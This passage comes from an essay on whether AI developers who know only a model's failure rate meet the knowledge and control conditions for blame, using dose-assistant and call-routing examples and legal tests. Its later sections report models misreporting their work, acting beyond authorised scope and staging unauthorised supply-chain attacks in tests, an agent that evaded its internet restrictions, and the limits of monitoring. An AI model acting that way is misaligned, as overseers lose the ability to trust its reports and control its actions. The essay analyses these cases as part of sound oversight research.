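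The builder may well be more certain of causing harm than the driver is. The pedestrian might jump clear, but somebody will almost certainly get hurt on a project that employs thousands of workers for years. Even so, most people think the driver has behaved far worse, and the law also treats her conduct as worse. If she was practically certain that she would hit the pedestrian, American law counts the collision as intentional, and his death could be murder. A builder who took reasonable precautions has usually done nothing wrong, though he may owe injured workers compensation. If he skimped on safety, the usual charge is negligence.

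The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, reaches this result only by narrowing its own rule. Under section 1, an actor intends a consequence if they want it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Taken literally, that covers the builder. Comment e therefore limits the knowledge test to actors who know that they will harm a particular victim or "someone within a small class of potential victims within a localized area". Its examples are a landowner who has a high-rise built, a company that runs a railway and a manufacturer of knives. All three can confidently predict injuries, but according to the comment none of them causes those injuries intentionally.

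The dose assistant's company is more like the railway than the knife maker. Buyers want a knife that cuts, and most injuries happen when the user's hand slips. Nobody wants an assistant that gives wrong doses, so the harm comes from the assistant working badly, even if a nurse could have caught the mistake.

Comment e makes a distinction but doesn't explain why someone who is surer of causing harm should be less to blame. Simons defends the distinction, with qualifications, using two principles.

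### Does more use make the developer more culpable?

Simons's principle about scale is that repeating an act or enlarging an activity does not by itself make a person more culpable. Suppose a careful driver has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone on each trip. If the trip is worth that risk, so is the next one like it. A delivery firm whose drivers make 100 million such trips a year can expect about ten deaths and is practically certain of at least one. Although the firm can predict a death, which a single driver can't, it has done nothing worse than 100 million people who each make one trip.

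The same reasoning applies to a model that seriously harms someone once in a million uses. Over a million uses, its developer expects one victim but may well see none. Over a billion, it expects about 1,000 and can be practically certain that there will be some. If certainty of harming somebody were enough to make the harm a knowing one, and the threshold for certainty were 99%, the developer would reach it at about 4.6 million uses. But nothing about the model changes at that point, and each user runs the same risk as before. A company could also escape the rule by splitting itself up, because a thousand developers, each with a copy of the model that people use a million times, would all stay below the threshold while causing the same 1,000 harms between them.

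The words "by itself" matter because growth usually changes other things too. Suppose a fix that would remove the failure costs $5 million. At a million uses, it would prevent one injury, and the developer might reasonably spend the money on a more common danger. At a billion uses, it would prevent 1,000 injuries at $5,000 each. A developer who was right to skip the fix at a million uses could therefore be negligent to skip it at a billion, although the failure rate hasn't changed. It would be at fault for omitting a precaution that had become cheap relative to the harm, even if it never calculated the chance of hurting somebody.

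Growth can also add uses that are less well justified. A one-in-a-million risk of serious harm may be worth taking to help nurses on a night shift but not to write birthday poems. The scale principle protects the developer only if the additional uses are as well justified as the original ones.

Simons also makes an exception for extremely unjustifiable risks. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway for fun doesn't know whom he will hit, or even whether he will hit anyone, but few people would judge him as they judge the builder. Criminal law already allows for such cases. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, describes the conviction of Marjorie Knoller for murder in California after her two dogs mauled a neighbour to death. Her liability depended partly on whether keeping the dogs posed a "high probability of causing death", and the court did not ask whether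 she knew that they would kill this neighbour. A developer that left a lethal failure in place because an almost free repair was a nuisance could not defend itself by saying it didn't know who the victims would be.

### When the developer learns who will be harmed

Simons's other principle is that knowingly concentrating a grave risk on one person does raise culpability. Suppose 1,000 people are digging a tunnel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the work. In a second case, the tunnel is otherwise safe, but the builder learns that the roof above one worker is about to collapse and tells him to keep digging. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but under Simons's principle the builder is more culpable in the second.

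There are at least two reasons to judge the second builder more harshly. Each of the 1,000 workers could sensibly accept a small risk in exchange for good wages, but no worker would accept near-certain death on those terms. The second builder can also save the man with a shout, while the first would have to give up the tunnel to completely avoid the risk spread across the workers.

A failure rate can hide either situation. Suppose the one-in-a-million failures of a dose assistant all come from a single kind of question. One question in a million concerns a particular drug for newborn babies, and the assistant always recommends ten times the right dose. If every such dose does harm, the figures look like this:

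| What the developer knows | Uses | Harms expected | Highest known risk to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate only | 1 million | 1 | 1 in a million |
| The rate only | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| The rate, and the question that causes the failures | 1 billion | 1,000 | Nearly certain harm |

The model, the failure rate and the victims are the same in the last two rows. But a developer who has discovered the pattern and leaves the assistant running is in much the same position as the driver who can see the pedestrian. The developer doesn't know the babies' names, just as the driver doesn't know the pedestrian's, but both know enough to stop in time. The software can recognise a question about that drug and age group when it arrives and refuse to answer.

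Statistical knowledge therefore becomes individualized when the developer can link a high chance of grave harm to a particular person or request while it can still act. There is no precise percentage at which this happens. With the detector described earlier, only about 1 flagged answer in 76 is wrong. That is a good reason to send the answer to a pharmacist, but it would be odd to say the company knew the patient was about to receive a wrong dose. It would be natural to say so if nine out of ten flagged answers were wrong.

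An AI system can also fail repeatedly with the same user. Suppose a man with paranoid delusions has long conversations with a chatbot that agrees with him nearly every time, and his sister sends the company the transcripts. Once the company has read her message, it knows that its model is doing this to him, whereas before it knew at most that the model sometimes does this to somebody. Hilbert compares a developer's duties after release to those of parents in a cyberbullying case, which established that parents must keep supervising a child once they have had notice of the child's harmful behaviour online.

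The Restatement's wording fits some of these cases badly. The patients on a hospital ward whose assistant has faulty instructions are a small class of victims in a localized area. Newborns who need a certain drug are also a small class, but they are spread over the world. A court that read comment e strictly might decide that the developer did not intend the newborns' injuries, even though the developer could have predicted each one when the question came in. Simons's principle about concentrated risk fits this case better, because each baby faces near-certain harm wherever she is.

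### Real victims and absolute numbers

The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has objected to the way lawyers and economists talk about "statistical" victims. As Simons reports her point, these victims are real people. The same is true of the 1,000 people the model will harm during the year, and their injuries will be just as serious even though nobody could have identified them in January.

That rules out one defence of the distinction, that statistical harm happens to nobody in particular. But Simons's principles compare how culpable different actors are, so he can accept that the victims matter equally. The two tunnel deaths are equally bad for the workers who die. Heinzerling's point is a stronger objection to a developer who sees "0.0001%" in a report and feels that nothing has happened.

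Hilbert goes further. He writes that in law, absolute numbers take priority over percentages, and "even a single case matters". His main example is OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that comes to 630,000 people. He adds that American courts have seen fewer than forty treason prosecutions in over two centuries, and that about 0.00005% of US flights have been hijacked, yet nobody concludes that the law should ignore either crime.

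The 0.07% counts users whose conversations suggest that they may be ill, whatever the cause, so it isn't a failure rate. Any service with 900 million users will have many such people. The figure is still important evidence of what OpenAI knows, since a company aware of 630,000 such users can't call it a freak event when one of them turns up in a harmful conversation. A single case of treason or hijacking is serious because somebody meant to commit it. Hijacking does show that a rare harm can justify expensive precautions. Hilbert notes that compulsory screening, which began in 1973, cut hijackings in the United States from dozens a year to almost none. But none of these examples shows that a careful act becomes more blameworthy each time somebody repeats it.

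Hilbert doesn't quite say that knowing the failure rate satisfies the knowledge condition. He grades responsibility by how specific a party's intention was and by what it knew or should have known about the rare outcomes, so a developer who knows only the rate is less responsible than someone who chose the victim. He and Simons could probably agree that a system used a billion times needs better monitoring than one used a million times.

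The two views conflict over a developer that has taken every precaution worth its cost and still expects 1,000 serious injuries in a billion useful answers. On Simons's principles, that developer is no more culpable than a small one that took equal care and expects one injury. If the absolute number of injuries matters in itself, the larger developer is more culpable.

Simons has the stronger argument about blame. Suppose a rival's model fails ten times as often but has only a million uses, and so injures about ten people. Judged by total injuries, the safer model is a hundred times worse, and its developer would become more culpable whenever a customer sensibly switched to it from the rival. Total injuries are a much better guide for a regulator with few inspectors, who can prevent more injuries by starting with the larger developer.

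Scale also affects blame indirectly, because more injuries give a developer more evidence. The small developer sees one injured newborn and can learn little from it. The large developer has 1,000 cases, and anyone who sorts them by drug will notice that they all involve the same one. A developer with many victims therefore has less excuse for knowing only the failure rate.

### Can anyone know that the next answer is wrong?

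Some philosophers defend a stricter knowledge condition, which requires a person to foresee the particular event. A person can know a lottery's odds without knowing which ticket will win, and in the same way, even a perfectly accurate failure rate doesn't provide knowledge of a particular failure.

If you buy one of a million lottery tickets, you can be 99.9999% sure that it will lose, but most people hesitate to say that you know this before the draw. They say that you know once you have read the winning number in a newspaper, although newspapers probably misprint numbers more often than once in a million. Enoch and Spectre note in *Statistical Resentment* that people remain reluctant even when the statistical evidence is stronger than the evidence they normally accept as a source of knowledge.

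In earlier work, the two philosophers and a co-author explained this reluctance with a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. A nurse who trusts an answer because 999 in 1,000 are right would still have trusted it if it had been the wrong one. If she looks up the dose in a published table, she will probably notice a mistake. The table may contain errors too, but her belief now depends on this dose rather than on doses in general.

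If the knowledge condition required sensitive knowledge of the particular output, nobody could satisfy it for a sampled answer that no one had checked. That is close to Matthias's conclusion, and it would excuse too much. It would excuse the man on the bridge, who has no sensitive knowledge that his next brick will hit a car. It would also excuse someone who organised a lottery in which the winner was shot, because they would not know beforehand which ticket would win, and nobody would accept that as an excuse.

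Enoch and Spectre consider the related question of how much evidence you need to resent someone. Suppose that almost everyone in your office speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs. It seems ridiculous to resent one colleague on the basis of that statistic alone. But you could fairly resent him if a reliable friend had overheard him doing it, even if your friend's word made his guilt no more probable than the statistic did. Courts draw a similar distinction. If many more people attended a match than bought tickets, a judge can't convict one spectator of gatecrashing on that basis alone. If a bus injures someone and one company owns 70% of the buses in town, it seems unacceptable to find against the company on that figure alone, although courts accept an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time.

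The same puzzle arises for praise, since it seems just as silly to praise a particular philosopher for courage because philosophers are generally brave. The idea that people deserve to be treated as individuals doesn't seem to fully explain the puzzle, because resenting a friend for something she hasn't done yet seems equally suspect, even if your prediction rests on detailed knowledge of her character. Enoch and Spectre doubt that a single explanation covers all these cases and suggest settling for a somewhat messy account.

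Their examples concern the person who blames, while the knowledge condition concerns the person blamed, so they can't directly settle what a developer must know. They do show that a failure rate alone doesn't justify blame for a particular error. A patient who falls ill after a hospital visit can't fairly resent the company for giving her a wrong dose merely because the assistant errs once in 1,000 answers. She needs evidence about her own answer, such as the log or a replay. Similarly, if one of a hospital's several vendors supplies 70% of the answers, that share doesn't establish whose model made the mistake.

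A physician diagnosing a patient is in a different position. She should use the statistics, and Enoch and Spectre say that she would be negligent not to. She has to act under uncertainty, the rates are the best evidence she has, and she isn't accusing the patient of anything. A developer deciding whether to release a model, add a check or block a topic faces the same sort of choice. The failure rate gives it the knowledge this decision calls for, although the rate would be poor evidence for accusing anyone of a particular mistake.

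Enoch and Spectre also raise the possibility that statistics can justify an attitude towards whoever fits a description, but not towards a specific individual. The developer's knowledge is also about whoever fits a description, since it knows that whoever receives one of the wrong doses will be in danger. They also observe that a lottery winner may reasonably be surprised, even though she never knew that her ticket would lose. Similarly, the dose assistant's company may be surprised to hear that Mrs Jones's answer was wrong, but not that some patient's was.

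### Is there a risk to know about?

The least demanding version of the knowledge condition requires only that the person knew of a risk. But it isn't obvious that there is a risk to know about, because with a fixed seed the chance of a wrong dose is already 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which.

Criminal law theorists have made the same complaint about nearly every risk, and Johnson sets out their argument. Courts say that they measure the actual or "objective" probability of harm. In a Texas case, a mother left her two children with her boyfriend, whose home had no utilities and who often used candles for light. The children died in a fire, a jury convicted her of recklessly injuring a child, and the state's highest criminal court ordered an acquittal. The decision depended in part on how probable the harm had been. But an observer who knew every fact that evening, down to the position of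 each candle, would have known for certain whether a fire would start. On this view, an objective probability is always 1 or 0, which makes it useless for judging anybody.

Theorists object to the seemingly obvious solution of judging the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it. They argue that there is no principled way to decide which facts this imaginary person knows, such as how much they know about the dangers of Presa Canarios, the breed that killed Knoller's neighbour. Some therefore conclude that only the actor's own beliefs about the odds should count.

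Johnson finds a different answer in the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute by the American Law Institute that many US states have drawn on. Under the Code, juries judge the nature and degree of a risk by "the circumstances known to" the actor. Knowledge has to be true and justified, so the calculation excludes the actor's mistaken beliefs and any facts she was unaware of. Given the facts she did know, the probability of harm is usually neither 0 nor 1. He argues that the drafters chose the word "known" deliberately, because elsewhere the Code refers to circumstances as the actor "believes them to be". Courts use a similar formula when they ask whether a police officer had probable cause for a search.

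This reading fits failure rates well. The company knows how the assistant did on a representative sample of questions, and given that knowledge, the chance of a wrong dose in the next answer is 1 in 1,000. The seed doesn't change that chance, because nobody at the company knew what it would produce. If managers wrongly believed that a pharmacist was checking every answer, their belief would not reduce the risk, though it might affect how much they deserve blame. Johnson offers his formula as a test of whether conduct was justified and leaves room for culpability to depend on something else.

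The formula also explains how a risk can jump without any change in the machine. Given the circumstances known before the developer discovers the newborn pattern, the chance of harm from the next question is one in a million. Once the developer knows the pattern, the chance is close to 1 for a question about that drug in a newborn.

The drawback is that ignorance also lowers the calculated risk. If the company never found out that one ward asks only about rare drugs, the rate for that ward, based on the circumstances the company knew, would still be 1 in 1,000.

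### When nobody measured the rate

The Code partly addresses this drawback by distinguishing recklessness from negligence. A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. A negligent person is not aware of the risk but should have been, given the circumstances she did know. So a company that never measured its assistant's failure rate can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the rate. It knew that the assistant recommends drug doses, that language models make mistakes and that nurses act on the answers, and those facts imply a serious risk even without a measured rate. Criminal negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care, while a claim for damages usually requires only an ordinary one.

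What the company should have known also depends on how hard it would have been to find out. The pharmacist's check of 3,000 answers takes 50 hours at one answer a minute. A company that puts a dose assistant into hospitals without spending a week or two on that check has little excuse for missing a failure rate of 1 in 100. A small company could reasonably not know about a one-in-a-million failure, because ruling it out by the same method would take decades. A large developer that can replay real conversations and grade them automatically has less excuse for missing a rare failure, at least if the failure is common enough to show up in such a test.

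A developer can be negligent for failing to investigate, but ignorance can still make it less culpable. A developer that investigates 1,000 complaints, finds the newborn pattern and does nothing will usually be much more culpable than one that never opened them, which gives a cynical company a reason not to look. Many courts limit this advantage by treating people who deliberately avoid confirming what they strongly suspect as if they knew it. A company that receives the complaints and tells its staff not to sort them by drug might well fall under that rule. One that never set up a way to receive complaints probably would not, though it could still be negligent.

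The hardest cases are failures that nobody had thought of. Before GPT-5.1, OpenAI had no category for calculator hacking and therefore no rate for it. At the time, it could plausibly say that it had not known to look. In June 2026, the company published its method of searching simulated replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour, which weakened that excuse for any developer with enough conversations to search.

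## Does control over a model's risk profile amount to control over what it does?

A developer that discovers a new kind of failure can retrain the model, block a topic or withdraw the product. These steps all change how often the model will write certain things, but none determines what it will write next. Whether the developer meets the control condition depends on whether this counts as control. The dose assistant's company controls its assistant fairly well if changing these frequencies is enough, but it has hardly any control if it must direct each answer.

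### What a developer can set

Developers and the companies that use their models have five main settings for changing a risk profile:

| Setting | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How likely each kind of output is | Which other behaviours change along with the intended one |
| Refusal threshold | How risky or uncertain a request must seem before the model declines | Risky requests that look ordinary |
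| Temperature | How often unlikely tokens come up | Whether the likeliest token is the right one |
| Permitted uses | Who may use the model, and for what | Whether people keep to the terms |
| Release | Whether outsiders can use the model at all | What the model does inside the company |

OpenAI used several of these settings for GPT-6 Astra. In its safety overview, OpenAI attributes the model's better behaviour to changes in training, from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It also trained the model so that staff can make it refuse more kinds of requests from users they consider high-risk. OpenAI adds classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of abuse, and searches for misuse afterwards.

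Most settings trade one kind of error for another. Suppose the dose assistant rates its uncertainty about each question from 0 to 100 and refuses to answer above a threshold. With the threshold at 50, it might give 100 wrong doses in 100,000 questions and refuse 700. At 20, it might give 40 wrong doses and refuse 6,000, and some of the nurses it turns away will guess. The company can pick any threshold, but the results at each one depend on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, which the company can't simply choose.

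Different parties also control different settings, which Hilbert divides into layers. Investors and developers choose the goal that training rewards, and developers choose the data and the corrections. The business that offers the product chooses its instructions, audience and safeguards, and the user writes the prompt. If the company that offers the dose assistant rents the model, it can restrict the assistant to adult patients but can't retrain the model.

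### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model would have appeared in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

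Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company had scrapped the model's release, in an article carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization".

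Jain's reasons concern how often the model misbehaved. Mint's article gives no figures, but it describes "higher levels" of deception and a model that wasn't reliable enough to release safely. OpenAI compared the model's behaviour in tests with its release standard, and Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI could make that comparison without knowing whose files the model would alter or which task it would overstep.

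A developer can completely control what the public receives from a model only by withholding it. But a withheld model can still cause harm inside the company. Mint reports that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

OpenAI had much less control over the profile that its training produced. It set out to build a better model and got one that was worse in two respects. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it still plans to investigate why. Part of the difficulty is that changing a setting affects more than one behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Jain said OpenAI has to find the right line between an agent that stays within its scope and one that gives up at an obstacle. Training that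 makes an agent more persistent may also make it persist when it should stop and ask.

"Staying within scope" covers more than one behaviour. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software that it depends on. A developer can therefore reduce the rate to zero on its own test while a closely related rate rises.

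OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak, or talk out of its refusals, so OpenAI adjusted its refusal boundary. The company therefore does control the risk profile, but largely by measuring what training has produced and then correcting or rejecting it.

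### Does the maker of a die control the roll?

Hilbert compares a language model to a die to argue about what a maker is responsible for when nobody chose the output. The maker of a one-sided die knows and intends the result, while the maker of a fair six-sided die intends only the odds. Hilbert concludes that randomness moves responsibility from the particular output to the design of the distribution. The maker has to answer for what he knew, or should have known, about the distribution's rare results, for whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and for whether he warned people.

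Hilbert illustrates this with a die that does damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row, and he puts the chance at 0.01%. That is roughly right for a number chosen beforehand. The chance of five sixes, for example, is (1/6)⁵, or 0.013%. But he also says that the harm doesn't depend on which number it is. The first roll can then be anything and only the next four have to match it, so the chance is (1/6)⁴, or 0.077%, six times as high.

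Even the 0.077% figure applies only to someone who rolls exactly five times. A player who keeps rolling will see a first streak after 1,555 rolls on average, and one who rolls 1,000 times has about a 47% chance of seeing at least one. Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility from the maker to the player, but a warning that gave the chance as 0.01% would do this poorly, especially for a frequent player. The maker can set the odds of each roll and still misjudge the risk, either by describing the harmful event wrongly or by underestimating how much people use the die.

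A larger difference between a die and a model is that the maker of a fair die can work out its odds from its shape, before anyone rolls it. The developer of a model is more like a casino manager who buys irregular dice from a foundry, rolls each one several thousand times and throws away the ones that land badly. She controls which dice reach the tables and knows roughly how they behave, but she didn't choose their weights, and her tests are unlikely to reveal a face that comes up once in a million rolls. Hilbert is right that the company "chose the process generating the distribution", but the company can fairly be said to have chosen only the parts of the distribution that it had measured, or should have measured, before release.

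Hilbert's argument doesn't require the die's maker to control the roll. He compares developers to a parent giving a 15-year-old a driving lesson. The parent can't fully control the car, even from the passenger seat, and is still liable for a crash. But a parent can be liable without deserving blame, as in the broken window example, so the comparison doesn't address the objection that moral blame depends on control over the event itself.

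A bolder answer is that reliable success is itself a form of control. In *The Contours of Control* (2014), the philosopher Joshua Shepherd analyses control in terms of how well an agent's behaviour matches its intentions, across many varied circumstances and not by luck. On this view, control comes in degrees. A darts player who hits her target 90 times in 100, from different distances and in noisy rooms, has a great deal of control, while a beginner who hits it once by accident has almost none. We still credit the good player with control even though nobody can predict which ten throws will miss.

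If this account extends to companies and the systems they run, the company that runs the dose assistant has a high degree of control over the doses, because it intends them to be right and 999 in 1,000 are. Matthias would deny that this is the relevant kind of control. He thinks a person controls a machine only if she can direct what it does on the particular occasion. The company never considers Mrs Jones's dose, whereas the darts player aims every throw.

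Shepherd distinguishes having control from exercising it, which explains much of this disagreement. When the good player misses, she still has the ability that makes her good, but that dart didn't go where she meant it to. Similarly, the company can have a lot of control over its assistant's doses in general, but the wrong dose that reached Mrs Jones was not an exercise of that control. Control over a failure rate is therefore control over what the model does in general, but not over the particular output that went wrong, and a person who has been harmed usually wants to know about that output.

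### How much control is enough?

Perhaps nobody needs to control each output if the machine is safe enough. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) defend a view of this kind in *Artificial agents*. They define a control gap as a case where an agent's control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A self-driving car lacks this ability, but its makers can build it to brake for a child as a considerate driver would.

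To explain how good the imitation must be, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare two drivers who each have an accident. One is drunk, so he reacts late, judges badly and exposes everyone on the road to an unacceptable risk. The other is sober and careful, but has the sun in her eyes. She has no control gap, because people accept that level of risk from drivers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that an agent has a control gap if and only if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. The acceptable level can be lower for machines than for people, since people may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not similar, avoidable flaws in a machine.

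They place the duty to close a control gap on what they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They suggest four ways to do it: making the machine a moral agent, keeping it under meaningful human control, engineering it for safety, and controlling it through social institutions. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) emphasizes distributing control properly among the people involved, which suits a model whose settings belong to several firms.

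On this view, the question about the dose assistant is whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, given what pharmacists achieve and what a better assistant would cost. The view does not require anyone to have directed the wrong answer. But a test based on risk does not measure control. A program that picks pictures at random for a ward's television has no control gap, because the pictures are harmless, even though nobody controls which one appears. An assassin who drives with perfect skill and knows that murder is wrong poses an unacceptable risk without lacking any ability. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can reply that their question is how much control an agent *should* have, and that the television program needs none. The reply works for machines, but it means that someone can close every control gap even if nobody controls what the machine does on a particular occasion.

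Indirect control can connect people to particular harms. A drunk driver, like a driver with epilepsy, could have arranged beforehand not to drive. A developer's control over a model's risk profile is also indirect, but it is weaker than the drunk driver's in one respect. He could have prevented his accident entirely by staying out of the car, whereas most of a developer's settings only make an accident less likely. A developer has an equivalent choice only when it decides whether to release the model.

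Other philosophers think control requires more than an acceptable level of risk. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, an idea they take from the debate on autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

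Neither condition requires anyone to foresee a particular output. The dose assistant's company could test tracking by changing only the child's weight in a question and seeing whether the dose changes as it should. An assistant that recommends the same dose at every weight fails this test, even if its overall failure rate is low because most of its patients weigh the same. An engineer who knows that the assistant samples its answers and sometimes errs could meet the tracing condition, but a manager who believes that it looks up every dose in a table could not.

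Random errors are a problem for the tracking condition, because when the assistant makes one, it doesn't respond to the child's weight as it should. If every output has to track the relevant reasons, no system with a random failure rate can be under meaningful human control, and the condition is as demanding as Matthias's. If the system only has to track them usually, the condition has to specify a rate. The more plausible reading is that the system should usually track them in every kind of situation that matters, which is stricter than requiring it to do so on average.

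### Two systems that fail equally often

Suppose a health service can choose between two automated phone systems that direct callers to an ambulance, a doctor or a pharmacist. Both send 1% of calls to the wrong place. The random system has a 1% chance of misdirecting any call. The patterned system misdirects every caller who stammers and nobody else, and callers who stammer make 1% of the calls.

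| | Random system | Patterned system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong directions in 100,000 calls, on average | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate for callers who stammer | 1% | 100% |
| Failure rate for other callers | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of at least one wrong direction in ten calls, for a caller who stammers | 9.6% | 100% |
| The same chance for another caller | 9.6% | 0% |

The two systems have the same overall rate but do very different things. If the health service controlled only that rate, an update could turn the random system into the patterned one without changing the rate. So whether control over the risk profile amounts to control over what a system does depends on how much detail the profile contains.

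With a separate rate for each group of callers, the profile shows the difference. A health service that can set those rates controls something that matters a great deal to the people who call. It could add more detail until the profile gave a probability for every possible call. For the patterned system, each probability would be 0 or 1, so the profile would list everything the system will do. For the random system, every call would still have a 1% chance of going to the wrong place, and the profile wouldn't determine which calls do. Controlling the profile is the same as controlling what the system does only if the system isn't random and the profile covers every possible input, and nobody can write such a profile for a large language model.

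A more useful level of detail lies in between, but it costs money. By the rule of three, the health service needs about 300 calls from a group, all correctly directed, to be 95% confident that the group's failure rate is no more than 1%. Callers who stammer make 1 call in 100, so a random sample would need about 30,000 calls to include 300 from them. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether the caller is over 70 or has a strong accent, divide callers into 1,024 combinations. Testing them all would take more than 300,000 calls, even if the health service could recruit equally from each. It therefore has to decide which differences between people are important enough to measure, which is a moral as well as a statistical decision.

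Matthias's standard has the strange result that the health service controls the patterned system better than the random one, because once it has noticed the pattern, it can predict exactly what the system will do with each caller who stammers. The service does have more power to put things right, since it can send those callers straight to a person. But if it leaves the system running, it is in control of a serious injustice, so more control over the outputs doesn't make them more acceptable.

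Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's test can distinguish the two systems if "risk to others" means the risk to each person, but not if it means the total risk, so the per-person reading is better. A 1% chance of a wrong direction may be tolerable for everyone, while a 100% chance is intolerable for anyone who might need an ambulance. Shepherd's account gives a similar result, because it requires success across a well-chosen range of circumstances, and a range without any callers who stammer is badly chosen. But no single number can then express how much control the health service has.

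The tracking condition separates the systems most directly. A caller's need is a reason to send an ambulance, but her fluency in describing it is not. The random system responds to the right things and sometimes makes mistakes, while the patterned system bases its decision on an irrelevant feature of the caller. Hilbert's approach also counts against the patterned system, since its maker chose a design that fails one group every time and probably had a reasonable alternative. That conclusion holds only if the maker knew about the pattern or a reasonable maker would have looked for it.

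### Stopping an output before it takes effect

The company can influence an output before the model produces it, and it can also intervene afterwards. For example, a pharmacist can check each recommended dose against a published table before a nurse sees it, and pass it on or stop it without having predicted what the model would recommend.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can control what nobody can predict. Matthias could accept it without conceding much, because when the pharmacist approves the dose, she knows what it is and what it will do. She has ordinary control over that decision, and if she has the time and information to make it properly, responsibility can pass to her in the ordinary way. The company, for its part, can't excuse itself by saying that the wrong dose was unforeseeable if it could have had the answers checked at a reasonable cost and chose to send them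 out unchecked.

Checking fails when the system acts faster than the checker. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 90 actions before the alert and about 900 more before the stop. This kind of monitoring limits the damage, but it doesn't check actions before they take effect, and the query had already gone out. Stopping the query would have required a barrier that held it back until something approved it. OpenAI's internet restrictions were such a barrier, but the agent found a gap in them.

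The volume of material to check is a separate problem. According to Hilbert, ChatGPT handles more than 20 billion messages a week. Checking them all at one minute each would take more than 8 million people working 40 hours a week. If a program passed on only the most suspicious 0.1%, people would still have 20 million messages a week to check, enough work for about 8,300 of them, and only the program would check the other 99.9%. Agents create a similar problem on a smaller scale. Hilbert describes a cyberattack in which an agent broke into another company over four and a half days. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack, and reviewing them at a minute each would take one person more than seven weeks of full-time work.

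A company can check less by reviewing only the outputs that could do serious damage, such as payments, deletions and doses for children, but it must then know in advance which outputs those are. Checking can also cause harmful delays. A nurse who needs a dose for a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a pharmacist to finish a queue, and a chat service that shows each word as the model writes it has to hold back the whole answer to check it first.

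The detector described earlier would still let through 7 wrong doses in 100,000 answers. A second detector that also missed 7% of errors, independently of the first, would reduce this to about 1 in 200,000, but two language models may well miss the same errors. Checking has made the company's product much safer, but the company still controls a failure rate, now that of the model and its checkers together.

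Fixed rules can give the company control over each output of a kind that it can define precisely. For example, code that blocks any paracetamol dose above a set number of milligrams per kilogram will block every such dose, whatever the model's random draws, as long as the code and the patient's recorded weight are correct. It won't block a dose that is below the limit but still wrong for a patient with liver disease.

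The faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public are especially damaging to this kind of control. An agent that goes ahead without asking permission skips the point where a person could have stopped it. A company can solve that by building the permission step into separate software, so that the agent cannot make a payment or delete a file until somebody approves it. An agent that misreports its work is harder to deal with, because the person who approves the next step often relies on the agent's account of the previous one. She would need to check the tools' own records, such as the log of changed files, which takes longer than reading a summary.

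## Which kind of predictability does the law ask for?

A company that controls only how often its product fails can still be liable for a single failure, because most legal tests don't require anyone to foresee a particular output. They differ in how specific the forecast has to be:

| Legal question | What someone must be able to foresee |
|---|---|
| Was the company careless? | The type of harm, and roughly how likely it was |
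| Was the product's design defective? | How often the design does harm, compared with alternatives |
| Did the company warn people adequately? | The type of harm |
| Does a high-risk system comply with the EU's AI Act? | The risk from each hazard, and the overall risk |
| Did a publisher defame a public figure? | That this statement was probably false |
| Is an output its developer's own speech? (a disputed theory) | The words of the output |
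| May a commander launch an autonomous weapon? | The effects of this attack |

### Carelessness and the type of harm

American courts don't usually treat an injury as intentional when a company could predict it only statistically, so an injured patient would normally sue the dose assistant's company for negligence.

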